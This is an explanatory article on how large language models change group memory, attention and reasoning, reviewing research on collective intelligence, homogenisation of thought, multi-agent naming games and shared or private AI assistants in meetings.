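# How Large Language Models Change the Way Human Groups Think and Decide

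## What collective cognition is

Collective cognition is the remembering, attending, reasoning and deciding that a group does through its members' interaction. Juries, surgical teams, school boards and the volunteers who write an online encyclopedia all do it. Many such groups now work with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can converse, write and reason in ordinary language.

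Suppose three colleagues at a small charity, Ruth, Tomas and Iman, have to choose a bookkeeper from four applicants. Ruth has phoned the referees, Tomas has done the interviews, and Iman has marked a short work test. They meet for an hour without using any AI. Tomas argues for the applicant he liked best, and the others mostly go along with him. Then Ruth remembers that the applicant's last employer was evasive about missed deadlines. They talk it over and pick someone else.

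Suppose each of them has a private assistant, a chatbot whose conversations with one member are hidden from the others. The evening before the meeting, each pastes in the four CVs and asks who looks strongest. All three get much the same answer and arrive in agreement. The meeting lasts ten minutes, and Ruth sees no reason to bring up her phone call. Now suppose they instead share one assistant in the team chat, where everyone sees its messages. Iman asks it what they still need to find out. Its list includes references, so Ruth brings up her phone call in the first five minutes.

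These outcomes are only illustrations and could easily be reversed. A private assistant might have prompted Ruth to write down her doubts, and a shared one might have posted a ranking so early that nobody considered anything else. In every version the same three people start with the same facts, but who hears what, and when, differs, and their joint choice depends on it.

### Memory, attention and reasoning

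*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) says a group's capacity to pursue its goal as a unit depends on how its members connect, what each contributes and how information moves among them. It takes its vocabulary from *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which holds that any intelligent system, including a group, needs memory, attention and reasoning.

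A group's memory depends largely on who knows what. One partner in a household may not know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking the other. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives this example and calls the arrangement transactive memory, a shared system for taking in, storing and retrieving information. Each person remembers the details of some subjects and keeps a rough directory of what the other remembers. Together they can draw on far more than either could hold alone, provided that the directory is accurate and they ask each other.

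Wegner and his co-authors tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people stayed with their partner and others joined a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on subjects such as food, history and television, expecting to be tested together. The researchers then separated them and counted every item that at least one of the two could recall. Couples remembered 31.4 items on average and strangers 27.6. For other pairs, the researchers made one person responsible for some subjects and the other person for the rest. Among these pairs, strangers remembered 30.1 items and couples only 23.8. Wegner and his colleagues acknowledge that the couples' advantage without assigned subjects is statistically weak. The evidence for the reversal is much stronger, and they attribute it to the assigned subjects interfering with an arrangement the couples already had.

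Software can have a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues describe a digital dashboard that tracked what each member of a team knew. It made performance worse in teams small enough for people to keep track themselves. So a tool can displace the directory that its designers hoped to strengthen. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* argues for calling the whole system a group memory, even though every fact is still in somebody's head or on somebody's disk. Its reasons are that members are not interchangeable, that the system stops working if one of them leaves, and that a group that splits up and re-forms may remember less well than before.

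A group's attention is what its members dwell on. A family planning a holiday can spend the whole evening on the hotel pool and never reach the flight times. Gupta and colleagues point out that the members' combined attention limits how much information a group can handle, so the group has to divide it. To do that, people need some sense of how busy the others are and what they are working on. Groups that manage this well often alternate between stretches of separate work and bursts of quick replies. A group can also have a decisive fact among its members and never discuss it. Experimenters provoke this failure with the hidden profile task, in which each member starts with facts that the others lack.

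Reasoning covers how a group combines its members' views. Four friends choosing a restaurant can vote, average their scores out of ten, defer to the one who knows the town, or argue until somebody gives in, and each method may lead to a different choice even if their opinions stay the same. Gupta and colleagues focus mainly on goals. If Tomas wants a bookkeeper who can start on Monday and Iman wants one who will stay for five years, evidence about the applicants will not settle their disagreement until they notice that their goals differ.

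A group also has to split its effort between exploration (searching widely for new possibilities) and exploitation (refining the best answer it has so far). Independent and varied views help exploration, while quick consensus helps exploitation. In the research that Hemmatian and colleagues review, groups that converge quickly do well on easy problems, but groups do better with a longer search on hard problems that have many tempting but mediocre solutions.

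The three functions overlap in practice. Ruth's phone call is a problem of memory if her colleagues do not know she made it, and of attention if they know but never ask about it.

### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single statistical factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They recruited 699 people and assigned them at random to 192 groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over scarce resources, and then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups and ended with an architectural design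 problem.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with 18% and 20% for the next largest factor. Woolley and colleagues named it *c*, for collective intelligence. In the first study, a group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the intelligence of the cleverest member. With 40 groups, neither of these lower correlations is distinguishable from zero, though a sample that small could miss a real but modest effect.

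Sixty-three people also attempted the design problem alone, and the correlation between their intelligence and their performance was 0.33. For groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and performance was 0.18, which was not statistically significant, whereas *c* did predict performance. This is suggestive, but chance could explain the gap between the two correlations in samples of that size.

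Groups had a higher *c* when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26). They had a lower *c* when speaking turns were more uneven, with a few people doing most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because the women in the sample did better on the emotion-reading test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

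Researchers have argued about *c* ever since. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples in 2017 and concluded that the data did not support a general factor across a wide range of group tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then collected 19 samples with 1,359 groups. They found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but that every attempt by independent researchers had failed in part or completely. Across the studies that measured it, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, compared with only 0.06 for members' average intelligence. These results seem to favour *c*, but three earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool results from many others) had put the correlation between average intelligence and group performance at about 0.28, and roughly 80% of the samples in *g versus c* were too small to detect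 effects of this size reliably.

The largest body of evidence for the factor comes from Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), who combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They found strong support for the factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from Riedl's own team and that published work by others mostly reaches different conclusions. In their own experiment, two factors fitted the data better than one, but the sample of 85 students in 29 groups is too small to settle much.

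Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since reanalyzed the 1,356 groups and report that a layered model fits best, with collective memory, attention and reasoning as its three parts. The fit was especially good in established groups, which had had time to develop habits. This supports the threefold division, but the data are the same as before and the team includes an originator of the theory. A single score for a group's intelligence therefore remains doubtful. The more modest claim that the way members work together affects results beyond what their abilities predict is better supported.

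### Process loss and baselines

Working together can also cost a group something. The psychologist Ivan Steiner, in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, set what a group could achieve from its members' abilities against what it does achieve. The gap between them is process loss:

actual performance = potential performance − process loss

Part of the loss is motivational. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* recounts an experiment from around 1913 in which Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on a rope in groups of different sizes. The larger the group, the further its pull fell below the sum of the individual pulls. Later psychologists called the drop in effort social loafing. Another part comes from coordination. Only one person can talk at a time in a brainstorming session, so everyone else has to wait. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation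 Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* reviews experiments in which groups whose members could speak whenever they liked produced as many ideas as the same number of people working separately.

A group's potential performance depends on the task. When a group pulls a rope, its potential is the sum of the members' strength. On a riddle whose answer is obvious once somebody gives it, the potential is what the best member can do. For climbers tied together, it is the pace of the slowest. Researchers therefore judge groups against several baselines, and a group can look good against one and poor against another.

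Suppose three people score 50, 60 and 70 on a test when they take it separately, and 66 when they take it together. The group has beaten its members' average score of 60 but not its best member's 70. Researchers who study human groups call beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy. Both terms also apply to groups of machines. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI agents working on three exercises from human group psychology consistently matched or beat their average member but did not match their best one.

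A nominal group has as many people as the interacting group it is compared with, but they work separately and the researcher pools their results. For the charity, Ruth, Tomas and Iman would each rank the applicants at home and somebody would average the rankings. Because both groups are the same size, the comparison isolates what interaction adds or takes away. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) used this baseline in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*. They gave online workers, alone or in teams of up to 32, one hour to find and map typhoon damage from 1,567 tweets. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they drifted towards easier jobs. Collaboration more than made up for this, at least in the four teams of 32, which outperformed an equal number of independent workers.

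When a group includes AI, the nominal group it is compared with needs the same AI. Otherwise the comparison mixes up the benefit of having a chatbot with the benefit, or harm, of talking to one another. Studies of people and AI also need a baseline score for the model doing the task without human help.

### Augmentation and synergy

Knowing how well the AI does alone makes it possible to distinguish augmentation from synergy, which are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that humans with AI do better than humans alone. Synergy, in research on humans and AI, means that they do better than the better of humans alone and AI alone. Suppose that people score 60 on a task, an AI scores 80, and people working with the AI score 72. There is augmentation because the people gain 12 points, but no synergy because the combination scores 8 points less than the AI alone. Anyone who cared only about the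 score would leave the task to the AI. Augmentation without synergy is also the average result in the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled.

When measuring what AI adds to a group, the "humans alone" baseline must be the group working together without AI. Suppose people average 60 when working individually, 66 when they talk to one another, and 72 when an AI joins the conversation. The AI has added 6 points. Comparing 72 with 60 would also credit the AI with the 6 points gained from discussion.

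## The argument that language models change groups, not only individuals

Nobody would find those 6 points without testing the whole group, once with the AI and once without it. Yet much of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from studies of one person and one system, according to Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. The argument that such studies are not enough has three premises:

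- Premise 1: A group's results depend on how its members interact, as well as on what each of them can do.
- Premise 2: LLMs change how members interact, by enough to affect the results.
- Premise 3: A study of one person with an LLM does not measure that change.
- Conclusion: Individual-level studies alone cannot establish what an LLM does to a group.

Experiments on human groups support premise 1, although researchers still dispute *c*, the proposed single factor for collective intelligence. Premise 3 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose three people each think of five ideas unaided and eight with a chatbot. Without the chatbot, they have between 5 different ideas in total (if their lists are identical) and 15 (if nothing overlaps). With it, they have between 8 and 24. The same individual counts could therefore accompany a rise in the total from 8 to 20 or a fall from 14 to 9. Comparing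 the lists would show which happened, but not what happens when the three people meet and talk.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, which needs evidence about what AI does between people.

### Three differences a machine can make

*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews settings where many people and many machines interact, from stock markets to Wikipedia. It gives three reasons why the results differ from those of all-human groups. First, machines behave differently from people. Second, people behave differently towards machines than towards one another, and machines also interact with other machines. Third, the presence of machines changes how people treat one another.

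A researcher can see how a machine behaves by studying it alone. The machines in the review tend to be faster and more persistent than people and harder to influence. These differences can change a group's results even if nobody notices the machine or changes their own behavior.

Researchers need at least one human participant to learn how people behave towards a machine, because the machine's strategy alone doesn't show it. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Some participants played against a person and others against a bot. The researchers told only some participants the truth about which they were playing. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when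 participants learned that they were playing a bot.

Observing a change in how people treat one another requires at least two people. In a 2023 experiment by Shirado and others, which Yasseri and colleagues also describe, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate with each other. When the vehicles had steering assistance, the drivers were less inclined to take turns making concessions, even after the researchers switched the assistance off. A test with one driver could have measured how well the steering assistance worked, but not how it affected the drivers' willingness to make concessions to each other.

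Machines can also improve how people work together. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots making occasional random moves helped networks of people solve coordination puzzles faster. The bots reduced deadlocks between the people themselves as well as between people and bots, even when participants knew bots were present.

None of these machines was an LLM. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the machines they review are relatively simple, and many follow fixed rules. Their evidence shows that machines can make all three kinds of difference, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot in a meeting does so, or by how much.

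### Knowledge, attention and false agreement

Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) discuss LLMs directly in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the article, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, lists the main benefits and risks. LLMs can translate and help with writing, so more people can take part in a discussion. They can also speed up the search for ideas, supply useful information, summarise different opinions and help people find common ground.

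One risk is that people stop contributing to shared stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting a question may get help sooner, but the next person with the same problem will find nothing on the site. A study of the first programmer would record only the benefit. Another risk is that readers come to believe most people accept a norm when they do not, because LLMs learn from online text and their answers may leave out minority views.

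These are reasoned possibilities, and Burton and colleagues conclude by calling for closer study. They do not estimate the size of any effect or judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The psychologists Anita Woolley and Pranav Gupta set out a theory in *Understanding Collective Intelligence* that a group needs memory, attention and reasoning. Woolley's research group explains in *Our research* that a group's composition and structure shape all three functions, which also affect one another. The theory suggests several ways a tool could affect a group. Gupta and colleagues have extended it to teams that include AI agents and discuss how the agents could strengthen each function.

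The theory also helps explain how one assistant could both help and harm the same group. If Iman asks the assistant about employment references instead of asking Ruth, she may get a faster answer, but she does not find out that Ruth has already phoned the referees. This weakens the group's memory even though Iman is better informed. If the assistant instead asks each of the three what they want from a bookkeeper, Tomas and Iman may discover that their goals differ before they start arguing about applicants, which would improve the group's reasoning. Woolley and Gupta's theory gives researchers a list of things to measure, but it does not predict which effect will be larger.

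### Machine culture

The same reasoning applies to whole populations as well as teams. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) start from the theory that culture evolves through variation (new ideas and practices appear), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some spread and others die out). They argue that intelligent machines are changing all three processes.

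The board game Go offers an example of variation. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite an analysis of 71 years of professional games, which suggests that the AI program AlphaGo led human players to new strategies and better decisions. Chatbots now transmit knowledge between people, and recommendation algorithms affect which songs, articles and videos spread. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people also select among AI systems, so human preferences shape those systems too.

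Whether machine discoveries last is less clear. In an experiment that Brinkmann and others published in 2022, people copied an AI's solution that was better than their own but unintuitive. Later learners did not adopt it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports a more lasting effect. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. Half the populations had three machines in the first generation and none afterwards, and the other half had only people. The machines' strategies persisted among people when the strategies were hard to discover but easy to learn and pass on.

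Because the researchers designed the task so that machines could find such strategies, the experiment shows that lasting change is possible, not that it is common. But both experiments needed chains of learners, because testing one person with one machine would have shown that the person could copy the solution, but not whether the solution would survive once the machine was gone.

One objection is that earlier technologies also changed groups. *Machine culture* gives examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600: gunpowder from China changed warfare, the printing press changed how ideas spread, and renewed interest in classical antiquity changed which ideas people valued. Brinkmann and colleagues can reply that each of these mainly affected one of the three processes, whereas machines affect all three. This suggests that AI may be unusual, but the argument that LLMs change groups does not depend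 on AI being unusual. If printing changed how Europeans thought together, LLMs may well do something similar, and nobody could have discovered the effects of printing by testing one reader.

Some of these papers also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Taha Yasseri co-wrote *Human-machine social systems*, the article by Burton and colleagues, and the 2026 review of behavioural sociology. Levin Brinkmann co-wrote *Machine Culture* and the article by Burton and colleagues, and Woolley also co-wrote that article.

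### The argument from homogenised thought

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes how LLMs could harm groups while helping every member. An LLM is trained to predict text, so it favours whatever is common in its training data, which overrepresents English speakers and wealthier people. Later training on human ratings narrows the range of its output further. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models and often accept a suggestion because it seems good enough. What they write becomes training data for new models. Over time, people come to express themselves, see the world and reason more alike, and groups lose the variety that helps them solve problems.

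The steps about the models themselves have the most direct support. When researchers had GPT-3.5 answer questionnaires about values 1,000 times, its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures. Using several companies' models might not restore the variety, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

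The claim that less variety leads to worse group decisions has weaker support. Sourati and colleagues write that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals. They cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, but its title claims only that diverse groups "can" do so, and its problem solvers were simulated. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that people who think very differently may find it harder to communicate and coordinate.

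Financial markets are a better example of harm from sameness. High-frequency traders are programs that buy and sell very quickly, and Tsvetkova and colleagues report that they tend to react alike to the same public information. This usually makes prices more accurate, but it can also set off a chain reaction. The programs did not cause the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, but they made it worse. It is unknown whether people who consult the same chatbot would react as similarly as these programs do.

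Sourati and colleagues also argue that LLMs reason on people's behalf, whereas books and search engines mainly supplied material that people had to absorb and adapt. They use this contrast to answer the objection that people have feared new media since Plato worried that writing would weaken memory. The contrast seems too sharp, because people have long borrowed finished arguments from newspapers and sermons, and a chatbot's user can question its answer or ask for another. Still, unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes a new argument for each person's question.

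The journal labels the article an opinion piece, although Sourati and colleagues had called their 2025 preprint a review. Most of the article's evidence comes from studies of individuals or of models on their own, but its claims about society are much broader. People who recall an event together, for instance, tend to remember the same details afterward and forget whatever nobody mentioned. Sourati and colleagues infer that LLMs could have this effect on millions of people at once, but the research they cite for it is about people remembering in groups. They acknowledge that no long-term studies have tracked how relying on LLMs affects memory and reasoning.

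Some of the studies do measure a group-level outcome. When researchers collect stories or ideas from separate users and compare them, the variety among them is a property of the collection, not of any one user. But these users are only a nominal group, meaning that their work is pooled without their interacting. People who meet may notice that they have all brought the same idea and look for another, or they may take the coincidence as proof that the idea is good.

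Yasseri and colleagues are similarly cautious about some researchers' proposal that people who get used to flattering, compliant chatbots will carry the habits they form into their dealings with one another. They find that nobody has established how long such effects last or how far they spread. Even a lasting change in one person's behaviour is not a social norm until other people expect and reinforce that behaviour.

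### LLMs as tools for studying groups

Testing these claims means studying many people at once, which is slow and expensive. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives*, propose that LLMs could help. They identify three "axes of complexity" that make groups hard to study:

- Structural complexity is the size and variety of the network of people and AI agents.
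- Interactional complexity is how sustained the relationship between any two of them is, and how it unfolds over time.
- Individual complexity is how much members differ in their beliefs, behaviour and culture.

They then suggest five roles for an LLM in research. As a participant, it does the task alongside people or other AI agents. As an interviewer, it questions people and collects their answers. As an environment, it simulates a world in which several people act, much as a game master runs a role-playing game. As a router, it summarises what many people have said and passes the information on. As a data analyst, it labels and analyses large records of group behaviour.

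Later work cites Sucholutsky and colleagues for the claim that LLMs alter collective cognition, but that is not their paper's main subject. They mention that networks of people and LLMs produce behaviour not found in pairs, and that AI is already changing social life. For both points they cite *Machine Culture*, a perspective article, so the citations lead to another theoretical argument rather than a measured effect on groups.

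Sucholutsky and colleagues describe an experiment on creative writing in social networks in which groups that mixed people and LLMs showed more diversity than groups of only people or only LLMs. This result complicates the fear of homogenisation. They also warn against relying on LLMs as stand-ins for people, because a model's responses often vary less than those of a real population, even when researchers give it different personas. A simulated group may therefore lack the differences that a study of collective cognition needs to examine.

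### The weak claim and the strong claim

The conclusion that individual-level studies are not enough can be read as a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that researchers need to measure effects on groups separately. The strong claim is that no amount of knowledge about a group's members and how they interact would let researchers predict those effects.

Some of the language in this debate suggests the strong claim. In the abstract of *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova and colleagues write that collective outcomes "cannot be deduced" from human or machine behaviour alone. In the introduction, they write more cautiously that such outcomes "cannot be necessarily deduced", and they want researchers to learn how to predict them. A sceptic could fairly say that "cannot be deduced" means only that nobody has yet built a good enough model.

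In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents by having copies of the same LLM play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five encounters and had no instruction to bring the whole group to agreement. The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words.

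In groups of 24, agents' initial preferences often predicted poorly which word the group would settle on. Some groups amplified their members' initial preference, others developed a strong preference although their members had started out neutral, and a few settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while GPT and Llama converged on "his", even though single agents from all four models had almost identical preferences. With GPT and the words "White" and "African", the probability of agreeing on "African" rose with group size, from 0.60 in groups of 3 to 0.72 in groups of 10, 0.98 in groups of 100 and 1.00 in groups of 1,000.

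These results support the weak claim, since testing an agent's initial preference would not have revealed what the group would do. Yet Flint and colleagues could also derive the behaviour of large groups from that of single agents. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have any of 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. They then described a very large population with the equation

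dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term subtracts agents as their memories change, and the double sum adds those whose new memory is k. Above a certain size, simulated populations behaved as the equation predicted. The equation also accounted for the failure of large populations of Llama agents to agree on two word pairs.

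The strong claim is therefore false for these groups. Anyone who knew only the agents' initial preferences would have found the groups' behaviour surprising, but someone who also knew how the agents responded to every possible history could have predicted it.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) take a compatible position in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. They argue that the behaviour of AI groups depends both on what the models learned in training and on how they interact. They reply to the objection that similar models will always behave alike by saying that even identical agents can produce different collective outcomes. The results of Flint and colleagues support this for small groups, where chance can decide which word the group adopts. But in large enough groups, copies of one model that reach agreement on a given pair of words settle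 on the same word every time.

People are much harder to model. Nobody can erase a committee's memory and rerun its meeting with 1,365 different histories. Its members also differ from one another, know each other outside the meeting and are not limited to a choice of two words. These practical obstacles are serious, but they do not show that prediction is impossible in principle.

The weak claim would be doubtful if individual-level studies accurately predicted group results. To check this, researchers could test people one at a time, with and without an LLM, use a rule fixed in advance to predict how much groups would gain, and then test the groups. If the predictions held across many tasks, group sizes and interaction structures, and not just for a few easy tasks, there would be little reason to run separate group experiments.

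The strong claim does not hold for all groups, because it has already failed in the naming game. A narrower claim about hybrid groups would be false if a model built from data on individuals and their interaction structure correctly predicted the results of new hybrid groups, or the probability of each result. Repeated failures to build such a model would make the narrower claim more plausible but would not prove it, because a better model might still succeed.

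## Where a language model can sit in a group

A hybrid group includes at least two people and at least one AI system. Predicting what it will do requires knowing its interaction structure, meaning which people and AI systems communicate with each other and what each of them sees. Hemmatian and colleagues treat such a group as a network whose nodes are people and AI systems. The effect of a position in the network then depends on whether a person or an AI system fills it. The links differ too, because two people communicate at a different speed, and with different kinds of trust and misunderstanding, than a person and an AI system do.

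They list eleven structures that are rare or absent in all-human and all-AI groups but natural in mixed ones. They label their predictions for five of these as conjecture and cite earlier work of very different kinds for the other six.

| Structure | What it is | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI hub | A person or an AI in the same central position | Conjecture |
| Orchestrator | One person directing many AI agents | Conjecture |
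| Gatekeeper or supervisor | A person who controls what enters and leaves a cluster of AI agents, or who checks its output | Conjecture |
| AI broker | An AI linking groups that otherwise have no contact | Conjecture |
| Escalation funnel | An AI that handles routine cases and passes hard ones to people | Conjecture |
| Ratio embedding | A few agents of one type among many of the other | Experiments with simple bots, and a theoretical framework |
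| Multilayer mirror | People acting through AI proxies | Research on AI agents with unequal information |
| AI edge controller | An AI that governs who meets whom or who sees what | An experiment on cooperation, research on language in teams, and a framework |
| Distributed memory, attention and reasoning | An AI that holds a group's memory or directs its attention, or several AIs whose judgements a person combines | Theory, and a study of medical diagnosis |
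| Centaur unit | A person and an AI working so closely that they act as one node | A position paper |
| Recursive delegation | Agents that create further agents | Research on AI agents, and a theoretical article |

An arrangement can have a citation without having been tested. Hemmatian and colleagues write that the effects of centaur units and recursive delegation need further research, although their table does not mark either as conjecture. They also warn that most evidence on hybrid groups comes from small, short studies, and they call their practical advice "design hypotheses".

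### Private and shared assistants

Google's assistant for video calls, Ask Gemini in Meet, can summarise the discussion so far or list its decisions. Only the person who asked sees the answer. Everyone on the call gets a notice that the feature is on, but the notice doesn't identify who is asking questions. People who have disabled Google's "smart features" cannot use the assistant, but others can still use it to process what they say.

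An assistant that one member consults privately mainly affects attention and memory. If Iman joins a meeting late and asks the assistant what she missed, the others don't have to stop talking. If she asked the group instead, Ruth and Tomas might give different answers and discover that they had not agreed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a shared assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program that sorts conversations into channels. Each channel has one Claude, and any member can watch it work or take over a request that a colleague started. In Fortune (2026), Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, called the company's earlier tools "very single-player" by comparison. Claude Tag is still a public beta and works only in Slack, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*.

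Colleagues who share an assistant can correct its answers together, and they don't each have to ask the same question. The assistant can also store part of the group's memory. Hemmatian and colleagues expect this to help large or scattered teams, but in small teams it may replace people's own sense of who knows what, as happened with the dashboard that Gupta and colleagues describe.

An assistant that everyone in a group consults becomes a hub. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that an AI hub speeds up agreement and so makes the group more likely to choose prematurely on a hard problem. A person as the hub would pass on less information, but might notice that something was odd and would be accountable for the result.

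### Counting the channels

Ruth, Tomas and Iman have three ties with one another. In general, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties. Giving each of the three a private assistant adds three ties, each visible to one person. A shared assistant also adds three ties, one to each member, but everyone can see it. The total is six either way. In a group of six people, both arrangements raise the total from 15 to 21.

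| | Three people | Six people |
|---|---|---|
| Human ties | 3 | 15 |
| Ties to AI, private or shared | 3 | 6 |
| Nodes added by private assistants | 3 | 6 |
| Nodes added by a shared assistant | 1 | 1 |
| AI ties hidden from each member, if private | 2 | 5 |
| AI ties hidden from each member, if shared | 0 | 0 |

Suppose everyone hears everything said in the meeting. In a group of three where each person has a private assistant, Ruth can follow four of the six ties, namely the three between people and the one between her and her assistant. In a group of six, she can follow 16 of 21. The share hidden from her falls from a third to just under a quarter, so private assistants might seem to matter less in larger groups.

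Counting time instead of ties gives the opposite impression. A one-hour meeting contains an hour of shared talk whether three people attend or six, though each person's average speaking time drops from 20 minutes to 10. If each person also spends an hour with a private assistant beforehand, a group of three has three hours of conversation that the other members don't hear, and a group of six has six hours.

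When group members each use a private assistant, they can miss both duplication and disagreement among the answers. If they all received the same recommendation, they may mistake it for several independent opinions. If they received different ones, nobody learns that the question was harder than it looked. Comparing every pair of answers would take three comparisons in a group of three and 15 in a group of six. But a mistaken answer from a private assistant initially misleads only the person who received it, while one in a shared chat reaches everyone at once, though any member may spot the mistake.

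A shared assistant can also hide things from a group, because people and assistant may be working from different records of the same discussion. Anthropic explains that Claude reads notes saved from public channels across the workspace, so its answer may draw on conversations that some members never saw. If somebody deletes a reply that Claude has already read, Claude keeps it. When somebody first calls on Claude in the middle of a long thread, it receives only part of what came before. The group also never learns what each member would have thought without the assistant's answer, unless members write down their views before reading it.

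Real teams can have both arrangements at once, since Claude Tag also replies privately to direct messages. If six people use the channel and also message Claude directly, the group has 27 ties, six of them private.

### An AI with a voice or a vote

An assistant becomes more like a participant when it speaks without waiting for a question. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described chats to which people could invite up to 20 others. ChatGPT followed the conversation and chose when to respond, without using what it remembered about members from private chats. OpenAI is now withdrawing the feature. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, although people outside the UK can keep writing in existing ones for now. The company says it wants a simpler product and still expects ChatGPT to become more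 collaborative.

Other products are moving into live meetings. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for November announce a beta of Claude Meetings, in which Claude joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant, takes notes, answers questions and makes documents during the call.

When a language model participates openly in a group, its remarks can change what the group attends to and how it reasons. It might raise an objection no employee wants to put to the boss. It might also take up time a quieter colleague needed. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may attach expectations to a machine's name, voice or job title, and may expect it to cooperate without feeling obliged to cooperate themselves. People could therefore defer more about money to a model introduced as "our finance analyst" than to the same model under its own name.

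Anthropic and OpenAI describe assistants that speak but do not vote. To see what effect a vote would have, suppose six people and one AI choose between two applicants, and each person is equally likely to favour either. The AI decides the result when the people split 3–3, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of their votes, or 31%. Each person is as likely as the AI to cast the deciding vote.

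If three copies that always vote together replace the one AI, they decide the result whenever the people split 2–4, 3–3 or 4–2, because five of the nine votes win. Those splits cover 50 of the 64 possible combinations of the six people's votes, or 78%. Real people don't vote at random, and the copies would matter less in a group that mostly agreed. But the example illustrates a danger that Hemmatian and colleagues point out, which is that anyone can clone an AI agent and a few near-duplicates can overwhelm a group's variety.

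They also predict an inverted U, in which a few well-placed AI agents help a group but too many harm it, because people who end up in the minority lose trust and shared understanding. Support for the benefit of a few agents comes from experiments with bots far simpler than LLMs. For the harm from too many, they rely on a theoretical framework by Cleotilde Gonzalez and others. One of the experiments they propose would measure the whole curve.

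### Facilitators and mediators

A facilitator steers the process of a discussion without supplying the answer. Microsoft sells one, called Facilitator, for its meeting software, Teams. Facilitator posts the agenda, or asks people to set goals if there is none. It shows a countdown, lists decisions and open questions, and takes notes that participants can edit. If people keep mentioning an absent colleague, it tags that colleague in the meeting chat. Everyone in the meeting except participants from outside the organisation can see its updates. It also answers general questions and searches the web, which goes beyond facilitating in the strict sense.

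A list of open questions could remind the charity's staff that nobody has reported on the references, but a countdown could end the discussion just before Ruth remembers her phone call. After the meeting, people who did not attend will know it mostly through the notes, and those who did may come to rely on the notes instead of their own memory.

An AI facilitator can also write to each member separately. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compares private and shared facilitation in an experiment.

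A mediator collects members' views, drafts a statement meant to express their common ground, and sends it to all of them. Members may see the draft without seeing one another's original words. This can help people who would reject a sentence because of who wrote it, but it can also hide a real disagreement. For example, "We want someone we can rely on" would satisfy both Tomas, who wants a bookkeeper by Monday, and Iman, who wants one for five years.

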